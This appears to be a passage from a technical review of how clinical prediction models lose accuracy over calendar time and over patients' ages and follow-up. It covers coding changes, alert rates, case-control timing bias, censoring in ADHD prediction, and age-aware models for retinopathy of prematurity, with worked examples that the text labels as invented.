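The researchers found shifts in 98 of the 1,010 tasks they examined (9.7%), and 62 of those were in 2020. Of the 36 from earlier years, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of these shifts came from changes in record-keeping. Between 2017 and 2018, for example, many laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the result under a new name. A model trained to predict a low value under the old name could correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys and still be marked wrong. When the researchers combined the old and new names into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 in 2018.

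Outside the pandemic, shifts that affected the whole insured population were uncommon from one year to the next. But in 93.0% of tasks, Ji and colleagues found at least one subgroup in which the older model did worse. Their program searched for the patients for whom the older model performed worst, and it could use the outcome to define the group, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer. A doctor could not identify such a group in advance. Still, the program confirmed each subgroup on patients it had not used to find it, so the losses are real, though many may be small.

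### Slow drift and sudden breaks

Models generally perform worse the longer they stay in use, but the decline is often slow. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained models on single years of Hong Kong intensive-care records, from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 with the oldest training data and 0.878 with the newest, a difference of 0.026 over nine years. It did not fall steadily with the age of the data, since the best result, 0.881, came from the 2013 data.

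Larger losses appear in a study of suicide attempts by Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, which used records from a Boston hospital network. The researchers measured loss as a share of a fresh model's advantage over guessing:

loss = (AUROC of fresh model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of fresh model − 0.5)

Models trained on a single year lost more than 17% of this advantage when eight years out of date. If the fresh model had an AUROC of 0.80, the old one's would be about 0.75. Models trained on all earlier years together lost 12.1% over eight years and 5.1% over two. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (2022), cardiovascular risk models also performed worse as the patients' starting year moved further from 1999–2000, whether the models used traditional statistics or machine learning.

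Sudden drops in performance tend to follow a change in how hospitals record data. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnostic codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) tracked a network trained to predict heart failure and stroke from data up to 2013. Its AUROC declined gradually until the switch and then dropped rapidly between October and December 2015.

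Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found the same break in intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict death in hospital, and tested it on every other year. Models did better on years that used the same edition of the codes as their training year, even though the researchers had grouped the old and new codes into common categories. The share of patients who died stayed stable, so prevalence cannot explain the break. The timing of the break is less certain because the database disguises admission dates, and the assigned years can be off by one either way.

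Yet *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) found that models predicting death in intensive care from the same database stayed fairly stable, as did models reading the same hospital's chest X-rays. The difference in inputs probably explains much of the disagreement. Fernández-Narro and colleagues used little besides diagnostic and procedure codes, so a change of codes affected nearly all of their models' inputs. The database's three-year date ranges may also have hidden some changes in Zhou and colleagues' results.

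Zhou and colleagues found much larger swings in model performance in an American cancer registry. In 1988, the registry adopted a new set of codes for how far a tumour had spread, and models that predicted survival from lung cancer improved sharply. In 2003, it stopped using those codes, and models that relied on them did much worse. Models also trained on records from before 1988 avoided this decline, apparently because they had learned to predict survival without the codes.

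A child's follow-up for hydronephrosis usually lasts a few years at most. At the rates found in Hong Kong and Boston, two years of gradual drift would lower a typical model's AUROC by less than two points, which is too little to explain a large drop between a child's first and last scans. A sudden change could explain such a drop, and researchers can normally look up the date of the change.

### A stable AUROC with more alarms

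Some calendar-time failures don't show up in the AUROC. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and found no significant difference in AUROC between any two years from 2018 to 2021, even during the pandemic.

But at one hospital, the share of patients for whom the sepsis model raised an alert grew from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share who had sepsis was 1.7% in both years. The researchers link the increase to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. Alert rates at the other hospital stayed level. Missed cases did not increase at the first hospital, and a separate analysis found no significant loss of clinical benefit, so the harm was mainly more false alarms, as it was in Toronto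 after the file repair.

Evidence from models in use is scarcer, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) points out. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Their AUROCs still fell by 0.02 to 0.07, and the largest drop was in a system that used CT and MRI scans.

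Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks, worsened earlier. The calibration slope, one measure of it, is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and less than 1 when they are too extreme. For a system that predicted the need for intensive care, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards. Over the same periods, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78.

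Kopanitsa compared these declines with changes in the data that reached each system. The slope fell most clearly when more inputs were missing, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not yet arrived. The standardised association with missing inputs ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems, while the association with patient demographics was never stronger than −0.06.

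This supports the view that workflow harms model performance more than changes in the patient population do. It provides little evidence about patient-time shift, though, because the analysis used averages for each system over time. The average age of a hospital's patients barely changes in two years, so it can't explain a trend in the model's performance, even if the model is consistently much worse for old patients than for young ones.

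### When age and year change together

Two possible causes are confounded when they change together, so that the data can't show which of them had an effect. Age and calendar time are easily confounded because of simple arithmetic:

date of scan = date of birth + age at scan

Suppose a hospital starts a registry with babies born in 2019 and follows them for three years. All the scans of newborns date from 2019, and all the scans of three-year-olds from 2022. If a network trains on the early scans and does badly on the later ones, the cause could be the children's growth or a scanner bought in 2021. In registries that enrol babies every year, the dates of scans at different ages overlap somewhat, but early visits still tend to come from older records.

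The same thing happens in whole populations. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) reports that the average age of emergency patients rose by 1.7 years between 2018 and 2023. Zhou and colleagues cite a more serious example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the ages of infected people kept changing, which distorted estimates of how much the death rate had improved.

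Tabulating sensitivity by year and age can separate the two causes. The invented figures below are for a network trained on infants scanned in 2019 and tested on other children.

| Age at scan | Scanned in 2019 | Scanned in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 90% | 79% |
| 3 years | 87% | 75% |

The registry contains only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which show a drop of 15 points. To fill the other two, researchers need three-year-olds scanned in 2019, who were born in 2016, and infants scanned in 2022. Reading down the first column, age costs 3 points when the year is the same. Reading across the first row, the change of year costs 11 points when age is the same. The remaining point is an extra loss that appears only when both change:

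−15 = −3 (age) − 11 (year) − 1 (both together)

In this example, the hospital should look at its equipment first. If infants in 2022 had scored 89% and three-year-olds in 2019 76%, growth would be the better explanation.

Sometimes most of the loss in performance depends on both age and year. Ji and colleagues give the example of a cancer screening programme that lowers its starting age from 50 to 45. A model trained before the change would be likely to miss cancers in people aged 45 to 50, because doctors had rarely looked for them at that age. Comparing only age groups might suggest that cancer is harder to predict in this group, and comparing only years would average the loss over patients of all ages, whereas the table would show it in a single cell.

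Disease can also be confounded with calendar time. In 2019, heart failure became a much weaker predictor of whether a hospital patient would receive a specialist consultation. In the insurance data, the share of people with heart failure who had a consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. The disease had not changed, but Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had stopped paying for these consultations, and heart failure is more common among its members.

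Exam year in this table is only a stand-in for whatever changed, so the columns should show the scanner or file format instead if the hospital recorded it. Birth year is the exam date minus the child's age, so a difference between children born in different years could look like an effect of age or exam year. For example, if doctors began in 2018 to detect milder swelling before birth, children born after that would differ from those born earlier. The table can also be misleading if the children who stop coming for follow-up differ from those who continue.

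The most common obstacle is having too few patients. Kwong and colleagues' data can be arranged this way, with the three datasets in place of years. The figures are observations of kidneys that went to surgery, where the child's age is known.

| Age at scan | Training data | First silent trial | Second silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 171 | 128 | 71 |
| 2 to 5 years | 9 | 6 | 0 |
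| Over 5 years | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The top row has enough data to show whether sensitivity changed between datasets among the youngest children. The other rows together contain only ten surgical observations across both trials. If the network had flagged five of the six surgical observations in the first trial's middle group, its sensitivity there would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to nearly 100%.

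## How training on early or young records changes sensitivity

Some expect growth and disease stage to lower sensitivity by causing missed cases. Khondker and colleagues compared first and latest ultrasounds without a threshold, so their comparison did not measure sensitivity. Their results and the expected fall in sensitivity could both hold for the same network, because a model can have the same AUROC at children's first and last visits and still miss far more sick children at the last.

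### Different errors with the same AUROC

Suppose a model's scores at early visits are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 0 in healthy patients, a mean of 2 in diseased patients, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The developers want 90% sensitivity, so they set the threshold at 0.72, which gives a specificity of 76%. Growth then shifts every score by the same amount, but the threshold stays at 0.72.

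| Scores at later visits | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 76% | 0.92 |
| All lower by 1 | 61% | 96% | 0.92 |
| All higher by 1 | 99% | 39% | 0.92 |

With curves like these, the AUROC depends only on the gap between the two averages:

AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The gap is 2 in every row, so the AUROC is always 0.92. But the share of sick patients the model misses rises from 10% to 39% in the second row. Even a drop of 0.44 in every score would raise that share from 10% to 20%.

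The curves need not be normal for this to happen. A change that keeps all the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, as Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) builds a statistical method on this property. The method assumes only that some order-preserving change would turn the two groups' scores into curves of the same shape, a fixed distance apart, and it calculates the AUROC from that distance.

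Pooling the visits also hides most of the problem. If half of the scans are early and half are late, and the late scores are lower by 1, the AUROC across all scans is 0.90. The pooled sensitivity is 75.5%, the average of 90% at early visits and 61% at late ones.

Whether a model trained on infants scores older children too high or too low depends on which measurements it has learned to use. If it uses the size of the renal pelvis in millimetres, it might score them too high and cause false alarms, because the pelvis is larger in a larger kidney. If it uses the size of the pelvis relative to the length of the kidney, it might score them too low and miss cases, provided that the kidney grows faster than the pelvis.

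Real models show this pattern across ages. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 133 models, each with a single threshold for all patients. Eight of the models detected skin cancer and eight detected glaucoma. AUROC did not differ significantly between age groups in any of these 16 models, but sensitivity and the false-alarm rate did in all 16. In the median glaucoma model, the age group with the most false alarms had 42 more per 100 healthy eyes than the group with the fewest.

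The other 117 models used chest X-rays. Within hospitals, the false alarm rate differed significantly by age in 116 of them, and the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, also differed in 64. AUROC can therefore stay stable across ages, but often doesn't. These comparisons are between people of different ages, and the models were trained on a wide range of ages, so they don't show what happens to one patient over time or after training only on young people. Some real differences in AUROC may also have gone undetected because the groups were small; the glaucoma test set, for example, had only 268 people aged 80 or over.

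Losses as large as those in the invented example are not unusual when developers apply an existing threshold to new data. In *ORDER-DR* (2026), a threshold chosen for at least 95% sensitivity to diabetic eye disease gave 94% sensitivity on test images from the same dataset and 43% on images from another. *Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* (2026) reports a similar loss over calendar time in patients who had undergone a procedure to reopen narrowed heart arteries. For deaths in hospital, most models had a sensitivity of 79–89% in the first test set and 52–72% in the second, while specificity stayed at roughly 87–96%. A downward shift in the scores would produce this pattern, but so could sicker patients with less obvious signs.

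### When the mix of cases changes

The spectrum effect can lower sensitivity even when no patient's score changes, because overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

overall sensitivity = Σ (share of cases at each stage × sensitivity at that stage)

Suppose the model finds 95% of cases at an easier stage and 60% at a harder one. If 80% of cases at early visits are at the easier stage, overall sensitivity is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%. If only 30% of cases at later visits are at the easier stage, it is 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%.

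Differences this large between stages are common in cancer tests. *Computational Approach Improves Diagnostic Performance Based on Tumor-Associated Autoantibodies* (2026) describes models that detect oesophageal cancer from blood samples. The best model detected 73.3% of stage IV cancers and 41.6% of stage 0 or I cancers. With the same two mixtures of patients, its overall sensitivity would fall from 67% to 51%.

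A change in case mix usually affects the AUROC, whereas a uniform shift in scores does not. In the invented example, if healthy patients still average 0, the model has an AUROC of 0.95 at the easier stage and 0.75 at the harder one, and its overall AUROC drops from 0.91 to 0.81 as the mix changes. Changing the threshold also helps less than it would after a uniform shift. Lowering it from 0.72 to bring sensitivity back to 88% would reduce specificity from 76% to about 50%.

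The Toronto network's AUROC was, if anything, higher on the latest scans, which makes a large move towards harder cases unlikely among those children.

### Choosing training records by time

The rule developers use to choose records can train a model on the wrong part of a disease, usually unintentionally, by selecting certain ages or stages. The boy in the invented hydronephrosis record had five scans and an operation in early September 2023. Three common rules would each keep a different set of his scans.

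| Rule | Scans kept | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| First visit only | 8 months | Grade 3 swelling |
| Age under one year | 8 and 11 months | Grades 3 and 2 |
| Last three months before surgery | 17 months | Grade 4 |

Training only on first visits includes almost every patient once, before treatment, but at different ages. It would also keep only 472 of the 1,643 observations in the first Toronto training set. An age limit keeps the children's anatomy more alike but excludes anyone whose disease appears later, and either rule would leave the boy's worst scan out of training.

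The third rule selects scans showing the most advanced disease, so a model would learn little about scans like the boy's at eleven months. Children who never have surgery have no operation to count back from, so researchers must pick some other date for them. When the model is in use, nobody knows which children are three months away from an operation.

### Counting back from the diagnosis

Such windows are typical of case-control studies, which compare the earlier records of people who developed a disease with those of similar people who did not. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "temporal bias" for the distortion that results when the records come mostly from one part of the path from health to disease. Its historical example is Lyme disease. The researchers who described the disease in the 1970s started with patients who had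 arthritis, so they recognised the ring-shaped rash that precedes it but not the earlier tick bite. A doctor who relied on their work would not have suspected Lyme disease in someone with a fresh bite.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on prediction using childbirth, an event with a well-known course. From American insurance records for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 of similar age and location who did not give birth that year. They trained one group of models on records from a single month, three months before the birth, and another on records from January, whatever the date of the birth.

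The models with the three-month window did best when tested on records chosen the same way as their training records. On January records, the more realistic test, their performance collapsed, mainly because they missed women who would give birth. Many of those due in the last three months of the year were not yet pregnant in January, and the models confidently predicted that they would not give birth. Models trained on January records did better on this test and were suitably uncertain about late births. A more complex network beat a simple statistical model on the first test but did worse than it on January records.

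Childbirth is an extreme case, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because the signs appear abruptly. The bias should be weaker for a disease that is visible from the start, as severe hydronephrosis often is, and it can't arise from inputs that never change, such as genes. In the experiment, models trained on late records missed cases at an early stage, which is the reverse of the usual worry about follow-up. This is good evidence that a mismatch in timing can cause missed cases, but it doesn't show that training on early records causes a model to miss late ones.

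The length of the window can change what a study finds. Yuan and colleagues used data from nearly 100,000 nurses to simulate case-control studies of olive oil and heart attacks. With a one-year window, olive oil seemed to protect against heart attacks. With a two-year window, only 41% of the simulated studies found a significant effect. Yuan and colleagues suggest choosing windows at random distances from the diagnosis, as long as the windows reach back far enough to cover the whole course of the disease. Alternatively, a study can start everyone's record on a date that doctors would know in advance, such as a birthday.

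Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, found a similar gap in intensive care. They trained a model to predict low potassium in the blood, using records that ended 12 hours before each potassium test. Its AUROC was 0.897 on test data chosen in the same way, but 0.740 when it made predictions every 12 hours from admission, as it might in a hospital. A model trained to predict at these regular intervals reached 0.829.

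More recent studies have found that case-control designs still make models look better than cohort designs do. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (2026) used the same source population, inputs and type of network for both designs. The case-control models had AUROCs above 0.80, while the cohort models, built from data that followed a whole group forward, had AUROCs of about 0.70. In *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) predicted cancers of the digestive system in younger people and also found that case-control models generally ranked patients better in internal tests. These cancers occurred within two years in 0.12–0.17% of patients in the cohort data, but cases made up about 9% of the matched case-control data.

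Overrepresenting cases in this way raises a model's scores. The asthma models trained on case-control data gave much higher probabilities than the cohort models. If a hospital flagged everyone above a certain risk, the immediate result would be too many alarms. Bayes' rule can correct for the excess of cases, but the corrected model still won't have learned any early signs that a late window excluded.

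Some models use information that does not exist yet when a doctor needs the prediction. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) rated 12 of 13 reports as having a high risk of bias in their choice of inputs, mainly for this reason. Seven of the final models used the total number of days the catheter stayed in, which is unknown on the day of insertion. Other models make predictions too late to be useful. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death at the moment staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care.

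### Training only on the first twelve hours

Sherman and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of early training, using 49,909 adult hospital admissions to predict death before discharge. They trained one model only on predictions made 12 hours after admission and another on predictions made throughout the stay. They then tested both at regular intervals throughout other patients' stays. The AUROC was 0.821 for the model trained only at 12 hours and 0.882 for the other.

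If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, the two AUROCs would correspond to sensitivities of about 68% and 80% at a specificity of 80%, a substantial difference in practice. This conversion is rough because Sherman and colleagues don't report sensitivity and real scores may be distributed differently.

The model with later records also had about ten times as many training examples. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, since a version trained on six random examples from each stay had an AUROC of 0.900, higher than the version trained on all of them. But that version still had six times as many examples as the early model, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the records' timing from the effect of their number.

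The lower AUROC also doesn't show that the early model missed more deaths, because false alarms about patients who survived would lower it too. The researchers counted a patient as flagged if any score during the stay passed the threshold, so a model whose scores rose gradually over a long stay would raise such false alarms. The median stay was 6.9 days, so any shift came from illness and treatment rather than growth.

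*Dynamic Mortality Risk Prediction in Myelodysplastic Syndromes Using Longitudinal Clinical Data* (2025) reports a similar decline with longer follow-up in a group of bone marrow diseases. A baseline model's AUROC tended to fall over successive quarters of follow-up, while a model using repeated measurements settled at around 0.8. The difference may be due as much to out-of-date measurements as to training, and the results became more variable as fewer patients remained.

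### Who is left at later visits

Patients don't leave follow-up at random. Surgeons operate early on the most obvious cases, which settles whether those children need surgery, and children whose swelling disappears stop coming. The remaining patients are often those in whom disease is hardest to tell from health.

The invented figures below are for 100 children whose scores and anatomy never change. The cells show how many the model flags.

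| | First visit | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Need surgery, severe from the start | 11 of 12 | None left (already operated on) |
| Need surgery, slow to worsen | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Never need surgery, swelling soon gone | 2 of 50 | None left (discharged) |
| Never need surgery, swelling persists | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 62.5% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 60% |

Both measures fall by about 20 points, although the model gives every remaining child the same score as before. Anyone who looked only at the totals might attribute the drop to growth. Both measures can rise instead if the children who stay are mostly those whose disease is getting worse.

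Some children leave before anyone knows whether they will need surgery. Statisticians call such records censored. If a family moves away when a child is one and surgeons elsewhere operate at three, the first hospital's chart shows no surgery. For each type of patient, the chance that a chart records an operation is a product:

P(recorded surgery) = P(surgery) × P(still attending at the time of surgery, given surgery)

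Suppose 95% of the severe cases are still attending when they need surgery, but only 60% of the slow ones are. The other 40% of slow cases would then carry the label "no surgery". A model trained on these labels would score slow cases too low, and a test that used the same labels would count many of the model's mistakes as correct.

### Autism and ADHD

Loh, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Binary Classification for Long-Horizon Diagnosis Prediction*, studied this problem in the Duke University hospital records of 43,536 children born between 2014 and 2020. They tried to predict attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from each child's records before age three. The average age at diagnosis was 6.2 years, but the records ended in June 2023, when a child born in 2020 was at most about three and a half.

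The study compared an ordinary classifier, which treats every child without a diagnosis as healthy, with a discrete-time network, which divides follow-up into intervals and estimates the chance of a diagnosis in each. The network counts a child who leaves follow-up at four only as undiagnosed by four. The study reported both a standard AUROC, which includes all the children, and an AUROC at age seven. The latter compares children diagnosed by seven with those still under observation and undiagnosed after seven, so it excludes children who left undiagnosed before then.

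| Model for ADHD | Standard AUROC | AUROC at age seven |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Discrete-time network | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The ordinary classifier was no better than guessing among children with known outcomes, even though it looked like the much better model by the standard measure. It had partly learned to predict how long a child would stay in the records. Children who left sooner tended to get lower scores (concordance index 0.734, where 0.5 would mean no relationship). The problem was milder for autism, which doctors diagnose earlier. At age five, the classifier's AUROC was 0.60 and the discrete-time network's was 0.70.

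Excluding children with short follow-up only partly helped. When the researchers trained the ADHD classifier only on children with at least five years of records, its concordance index was still 0.605. The exclusion also changes which patients are in the training data, because disadvantaged families are among those who tend to have shorter records.

To check that incomplete follow-up was the cause, Loh and colleagues studied recurrent ear infections, which doctors mostly diagnose early enough to appear in the records. They cut off follow-up in the training data at 1.2 years and tested the models on the original records. The ordinary classifier's probabilities became too low and it ranked patients less accurately, while the discrete-time network did about as well as before. This is strong evidence because the two versions of the training data came from the same children's records and differed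 only in length of follow-up.

The study doesn't report sensitivity, but a model that underestimates risk will miss more cases at any fixed risk threshold. The size of this effect depends on how late the diagnosis comes. With the original follow-up, the ordinary classifier did as well as the discrete-time network for ear infections and slightly better for food allergy.

Hydronephrosis also violates the discrete-time network's assumption that leaving the records is unrelated to a child's future risk. Many of these children leave because the swelling has gone, so treating their outcomes as unknown could exaggerate their risk, and labeling them healthy is nearly right. Researchers would need to know why each child stopped coming to label the others correctly.

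### How few studies measure sensitivity directly

Very few studies train a model on one age group or one part of follow-up and then report its sensitivity on another. One that does is on dengue, a mosquito-borne viral infection. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) trained the same simple model on five datasets from Southeast Asia, using patients' age, white blood cell count and platelet count. Two datasets contained only children, one only adults, and two all ages.

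The models trained on children did badly on the datasets with all ages, with AUROCs as low as 0.547. When the researchers removed patients aged 16 or over from those test sets, the AUROC rose, and in most cases sensitivity and specificity at the original threshold became more balanced. The hospitals and models were the same in both tests, which suggests that the difference in age had lowered performance. Models trained on older patients lost little performance when tested on children. Those trained on all ages had AUROCs above 0.75 in children, and the model trained on adults also predicted well.

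Part of the failure comes from using logistic regression, in which each extra year of age changes the log-odds of disease by the same amount. If that amount were estimated from children as 0.1, the model would give a 60-year-old about 150 times the odds of a 10-year-old with identical blood counts. A support vector machine, which is more flexible, was less sensitive to the range of ages. An image network doesn't extend a straight line in this way unless its developers build one in, so the size of the loss in dengue is weak evidence about ultrasound.

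Matching the ages didn't always correct the errors at the threshold. One model, with a threshold of 0.64, came from a dataset in which 61% of patients had dengue. On a dataset in which 16% had dengue, its sensitivity and specificity stayed unbalanced even after the researchers matched the ages. Age was only one of several differences between the datasets, as in the Toronto silent trial.

Missed cases are not always the main problem when software for adults is used on children. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) tested a commercial program for adults on 958 children. Sensitivity was 88.1% at ages two to six and 86.2% at ages seven to fourteen, but specificity was only 74% in the younger group, compared with 90.3% in the older one, so the program's main fault in the younger children was false alarms.

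*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (2026), a review, found that performance fell most in children under two. In one study it covers, a program detected only 50% of collapsed lungs in this age group, and changing the threshold raised that to 60%. If growth had only shifted the scores, a new threshold could have restored the original sensitivity without extra false alarms. The small gain suggests that the program also ranked these children poorly, although its operators may have been unwilling to accept more false alarms.

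Other studies have a suitable design but measure something other than sensitivity. Lin and colleagues' experiment on early and late newborns measured errors in fibre directions. *International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes* (2026) reports that a model trained on adults identified one type of leukaemia in children with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.92 at the best adult hospital, and that retraining on children helped substantially. *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition* (2026) found that models trained on younger people transferred to older people better than the reverse, the opposite of the pattern in dengue. But even the best of these models predicted very little, with correlations of at most 0.10 between predicted and actual test scores.

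Sensitivity can also rise over follow-up because longer records give the model more information about each patient, not because of which patients it was trained on. In *A machine learning approach to predict quality of life changes* (2023), a model that predicted which patients with Parkinson's disease would get worse had a sensitivity of 48% with two months of each patient's records and 70% with ten months.

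One counterexample is *A Comparison of Machine Learning Approaches to Activity Classification Using IMU Data* (2026), which trained models to recognise activities from motion sensors worn by people over ten, then tested them on younger children. The results were largely similar to those from training on mixed ages, even though coordination improves greatly during childhood.

No study seems to have made the decisive comparison yet for repeated examinations of the same patients. Researchers would need to train one model on early visits and another on the same number of records from all visits, fix both thresholds in advance, and count the cases each model misses at later visits.

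## Whether age-aware and longitudinal models correct the problem

Developers have five main ways to build a model that allows for changes in the data as a patient grows or a disease progresses. They can pool every visit in one training set, give the model the patient's age, train a separate model for each age band, update predictions at set times for patients still at risk, or model the measurements and the outcome together. These methods can help when growth or disease changes what a sign means, but not when an early scan shows no sign at all.

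Much of the evidence comes from studies of retinopathy of prematurity (ROP), an eye disease in babies born early. Doctors know these babies' ages to the day and examine their eyes many times within a few months, and national registries record who needed treatment.

### A risk that rises and then passes

When a baby is born very early, blood vessels have not yet grown across the whole retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In retinopathy of prematurity (ROP), the vessels grow abnormally, and in the worst cases they detach the retina. Timely treatment can prevent blindness. Swedish doctors start screening at 31 weeks of postmenstrual age or six weeks after birth, whichever is later, and continue until the baby needs treatment or vessels cover the retina.

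Most of these examinations find nothing to treat. Pivodic, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and updating of DIGIROP prediction models*, studied 1,530 infants born in 2021–2023 and screened in Sweden, of whom 85 (5.6%) received treatment. Untreated infants had an average of 6.2 examinations, and treated infants had 19.3. The examinations are stressful for infants, so most ROP models are designed to release as many as possible from screening without missing any who will need treatment.

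Two clocks matter here, and they differ by the baby's gestational age at birth:

postmenstrual age = gestational age at birth + age since birth

*Individual Risk Prediction for Sight-Threatening Retinopathy of Prematurity Using Birth Characteristics* found that the risk of needing treatment rose until 12 weeks after birth, regardless of gestational age. The peak therefore falls at a postmenstrual age of 36 weeks for a baby born at 24 weeks and 40 weeks for one born at 28. A model that used postmenstrual age alone would merge the two peaks.

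The rise is visible in the Swedish data from 2021–2023. Pivodic and colleagues report how many of the infants who were eventually treated were still untreated at each week, and the table is calculated from those counts.

| Weeks after birth | Infants not yet treated | Treated in the next four weeks | Four-week risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,529 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 1,528 | 27 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1,524 | 47 | 3.1% |

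By week 14, the risk was falling. Only 32 of the remaining 1,477 infants needed treatment later, the last at 31 weeks. Infants were treated at an average age of 13.4 weeks, or about 38 weeks postmenstrual age. The risk passes because the vessels eventually reach the edge of the retina, leaving no immature tissue for the disease to affect.

The average four-week risk grew tenfold between weeks 6 and 10. A model that ignored age would give the same risk to a baby examined at week 6 and a baby examined at week 10 if their eyes looked identical.

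### One child's scans under five methods

The boy in the invented hydronephrosis record had scans at 8, 11, 17, 20 and 24 months and an operation at 18 months. Each method would make different training data from his record.

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Pool all visits | Five separate scans, all labelled "surgery", unless the developers remove the two taken after the operation |
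| Add age as an input | The same scans, each with his age attached |
| One model per age band | Scans at 8 and 11 months for the model of infants under one, those at 17 and 20 months for the model of one-year-olds, and the one at 24 months for the model of two-year-olds |
| Landmarking at 9, 15 and 21 months, looking six months ahead | At 9 months, the 8-month scan with the label "no surgery"; at 15 months, the 11-month scan with the label "surgery"; at 21 months, nothing, because he has already had the operation |
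| Joint model | One curve through his measurements up to 17 months, linked to an operation at 18 months |

### Pooling every visit

The Toronto group pooled its visits. Pooling works if a given finding implies the same risk at every visit, or if the image shows roughly how old the patient is. A large kidney probably belongs to an older child, so a network could in principle learn different rules for different ages without age as an input. Pooling fails when a finding implies different risks at different ages and nothing else in the image indicates the age, or when some ages have too few examples to learn from.

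Treating every examination as a separate example also gives more weight to patients who have more examinations. The treated infants in Sweden were 5.6% of the babies, but at 19.3 examinations each they account for about 15% of all examinations. Treatment would therefore be nearly three times as common in the training data as it was among the babies. Some of those examinations may have followed treatment, so the exact share is uncertain. Developers can correct the imbalance by dividing each examination's weight by the patient's total number of examinations.

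### Adding age as an input

The simplest way to add age t to a model with one measurement x is another term in a logistic regression:

log-odds of disease = a + b·x + c·t

The new term raises or lowers the risk of everyone at a given age. That is enough if the disease only becomes more or less common, but the measurement still has the same effect b at every age. If its meaning changes, the model also needs the product of the two:

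log-odds of disease = a + b·x + c·t + d·x·t

The effect of x is now b + d·t. For T1 contrast in the infant brain, which reverses during the first year, b might be 0.7 and d might be −0.1 per month. Brightness would then be evidence for grey matter in a newborn, uninformative at seven months and evidence against it after that. Without the product of x and t, the model would use a single effect for all ages, which would be wrong at most of them.

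Neural networks can learn such products on their own if their training data include both sick and healthy patients at each age. In Toronto, where hardly any surgical cases were over age two, adding age changed little.

Age can also be a proxy for something other than growth, such as illness. If a hospital discharges healthy children by their second birthday, nearly everyone who still attends at three is sick, and the model will learn to associate being three with illness. When the hospital starts to follow healthy children for longer, the model will raise false alarms for healthy three-year-olds.

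A 2026 model for ROP uses gestational age, postmenstrual age and a score for how abnormal the retinal vessels look to predict whether a baby will need treatment within two weeks. The vessel score can come from software or a doctor. In a simulation, the model cut the number of examinations by 28% in data from the i-ROP consortium, a group of hospitals that share ROP images, and by 39% in data from Stanford's screening network, without missing any baby who needed treatment. Adding the vessel score to gestational age raised the AUROC by 0.13 in the i-ROP data and 0.08 in the Stanford data. This shows the value of examining the eye, but not how much postmenstrual age improved the predictions. The simulation used old records, and nobody has yet followed the model's examination schedule in practice.

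### A separate model for each week

Training one model per age band lets every effect differ between bands. It assumes effects are constant within a band and requires enough cases in each one. A patient's predicted risk can also jump on the day they move from one band to the next, even though nothing else about them has changed.

The best-studied example is DIGIROP-Screen, which Pivodic, Johansson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Development and validation of a new clinical decision support tool*. They developed it from the Swedish registry's records of 6,991 infants born at 24 to 30 weeks between 2007 and 2017, of whom 287 received treatment. It works in two steps:

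1. An earlier model, DIGIROP-Birth, estimates the baby's risk from gestational age, birth weight and sex.
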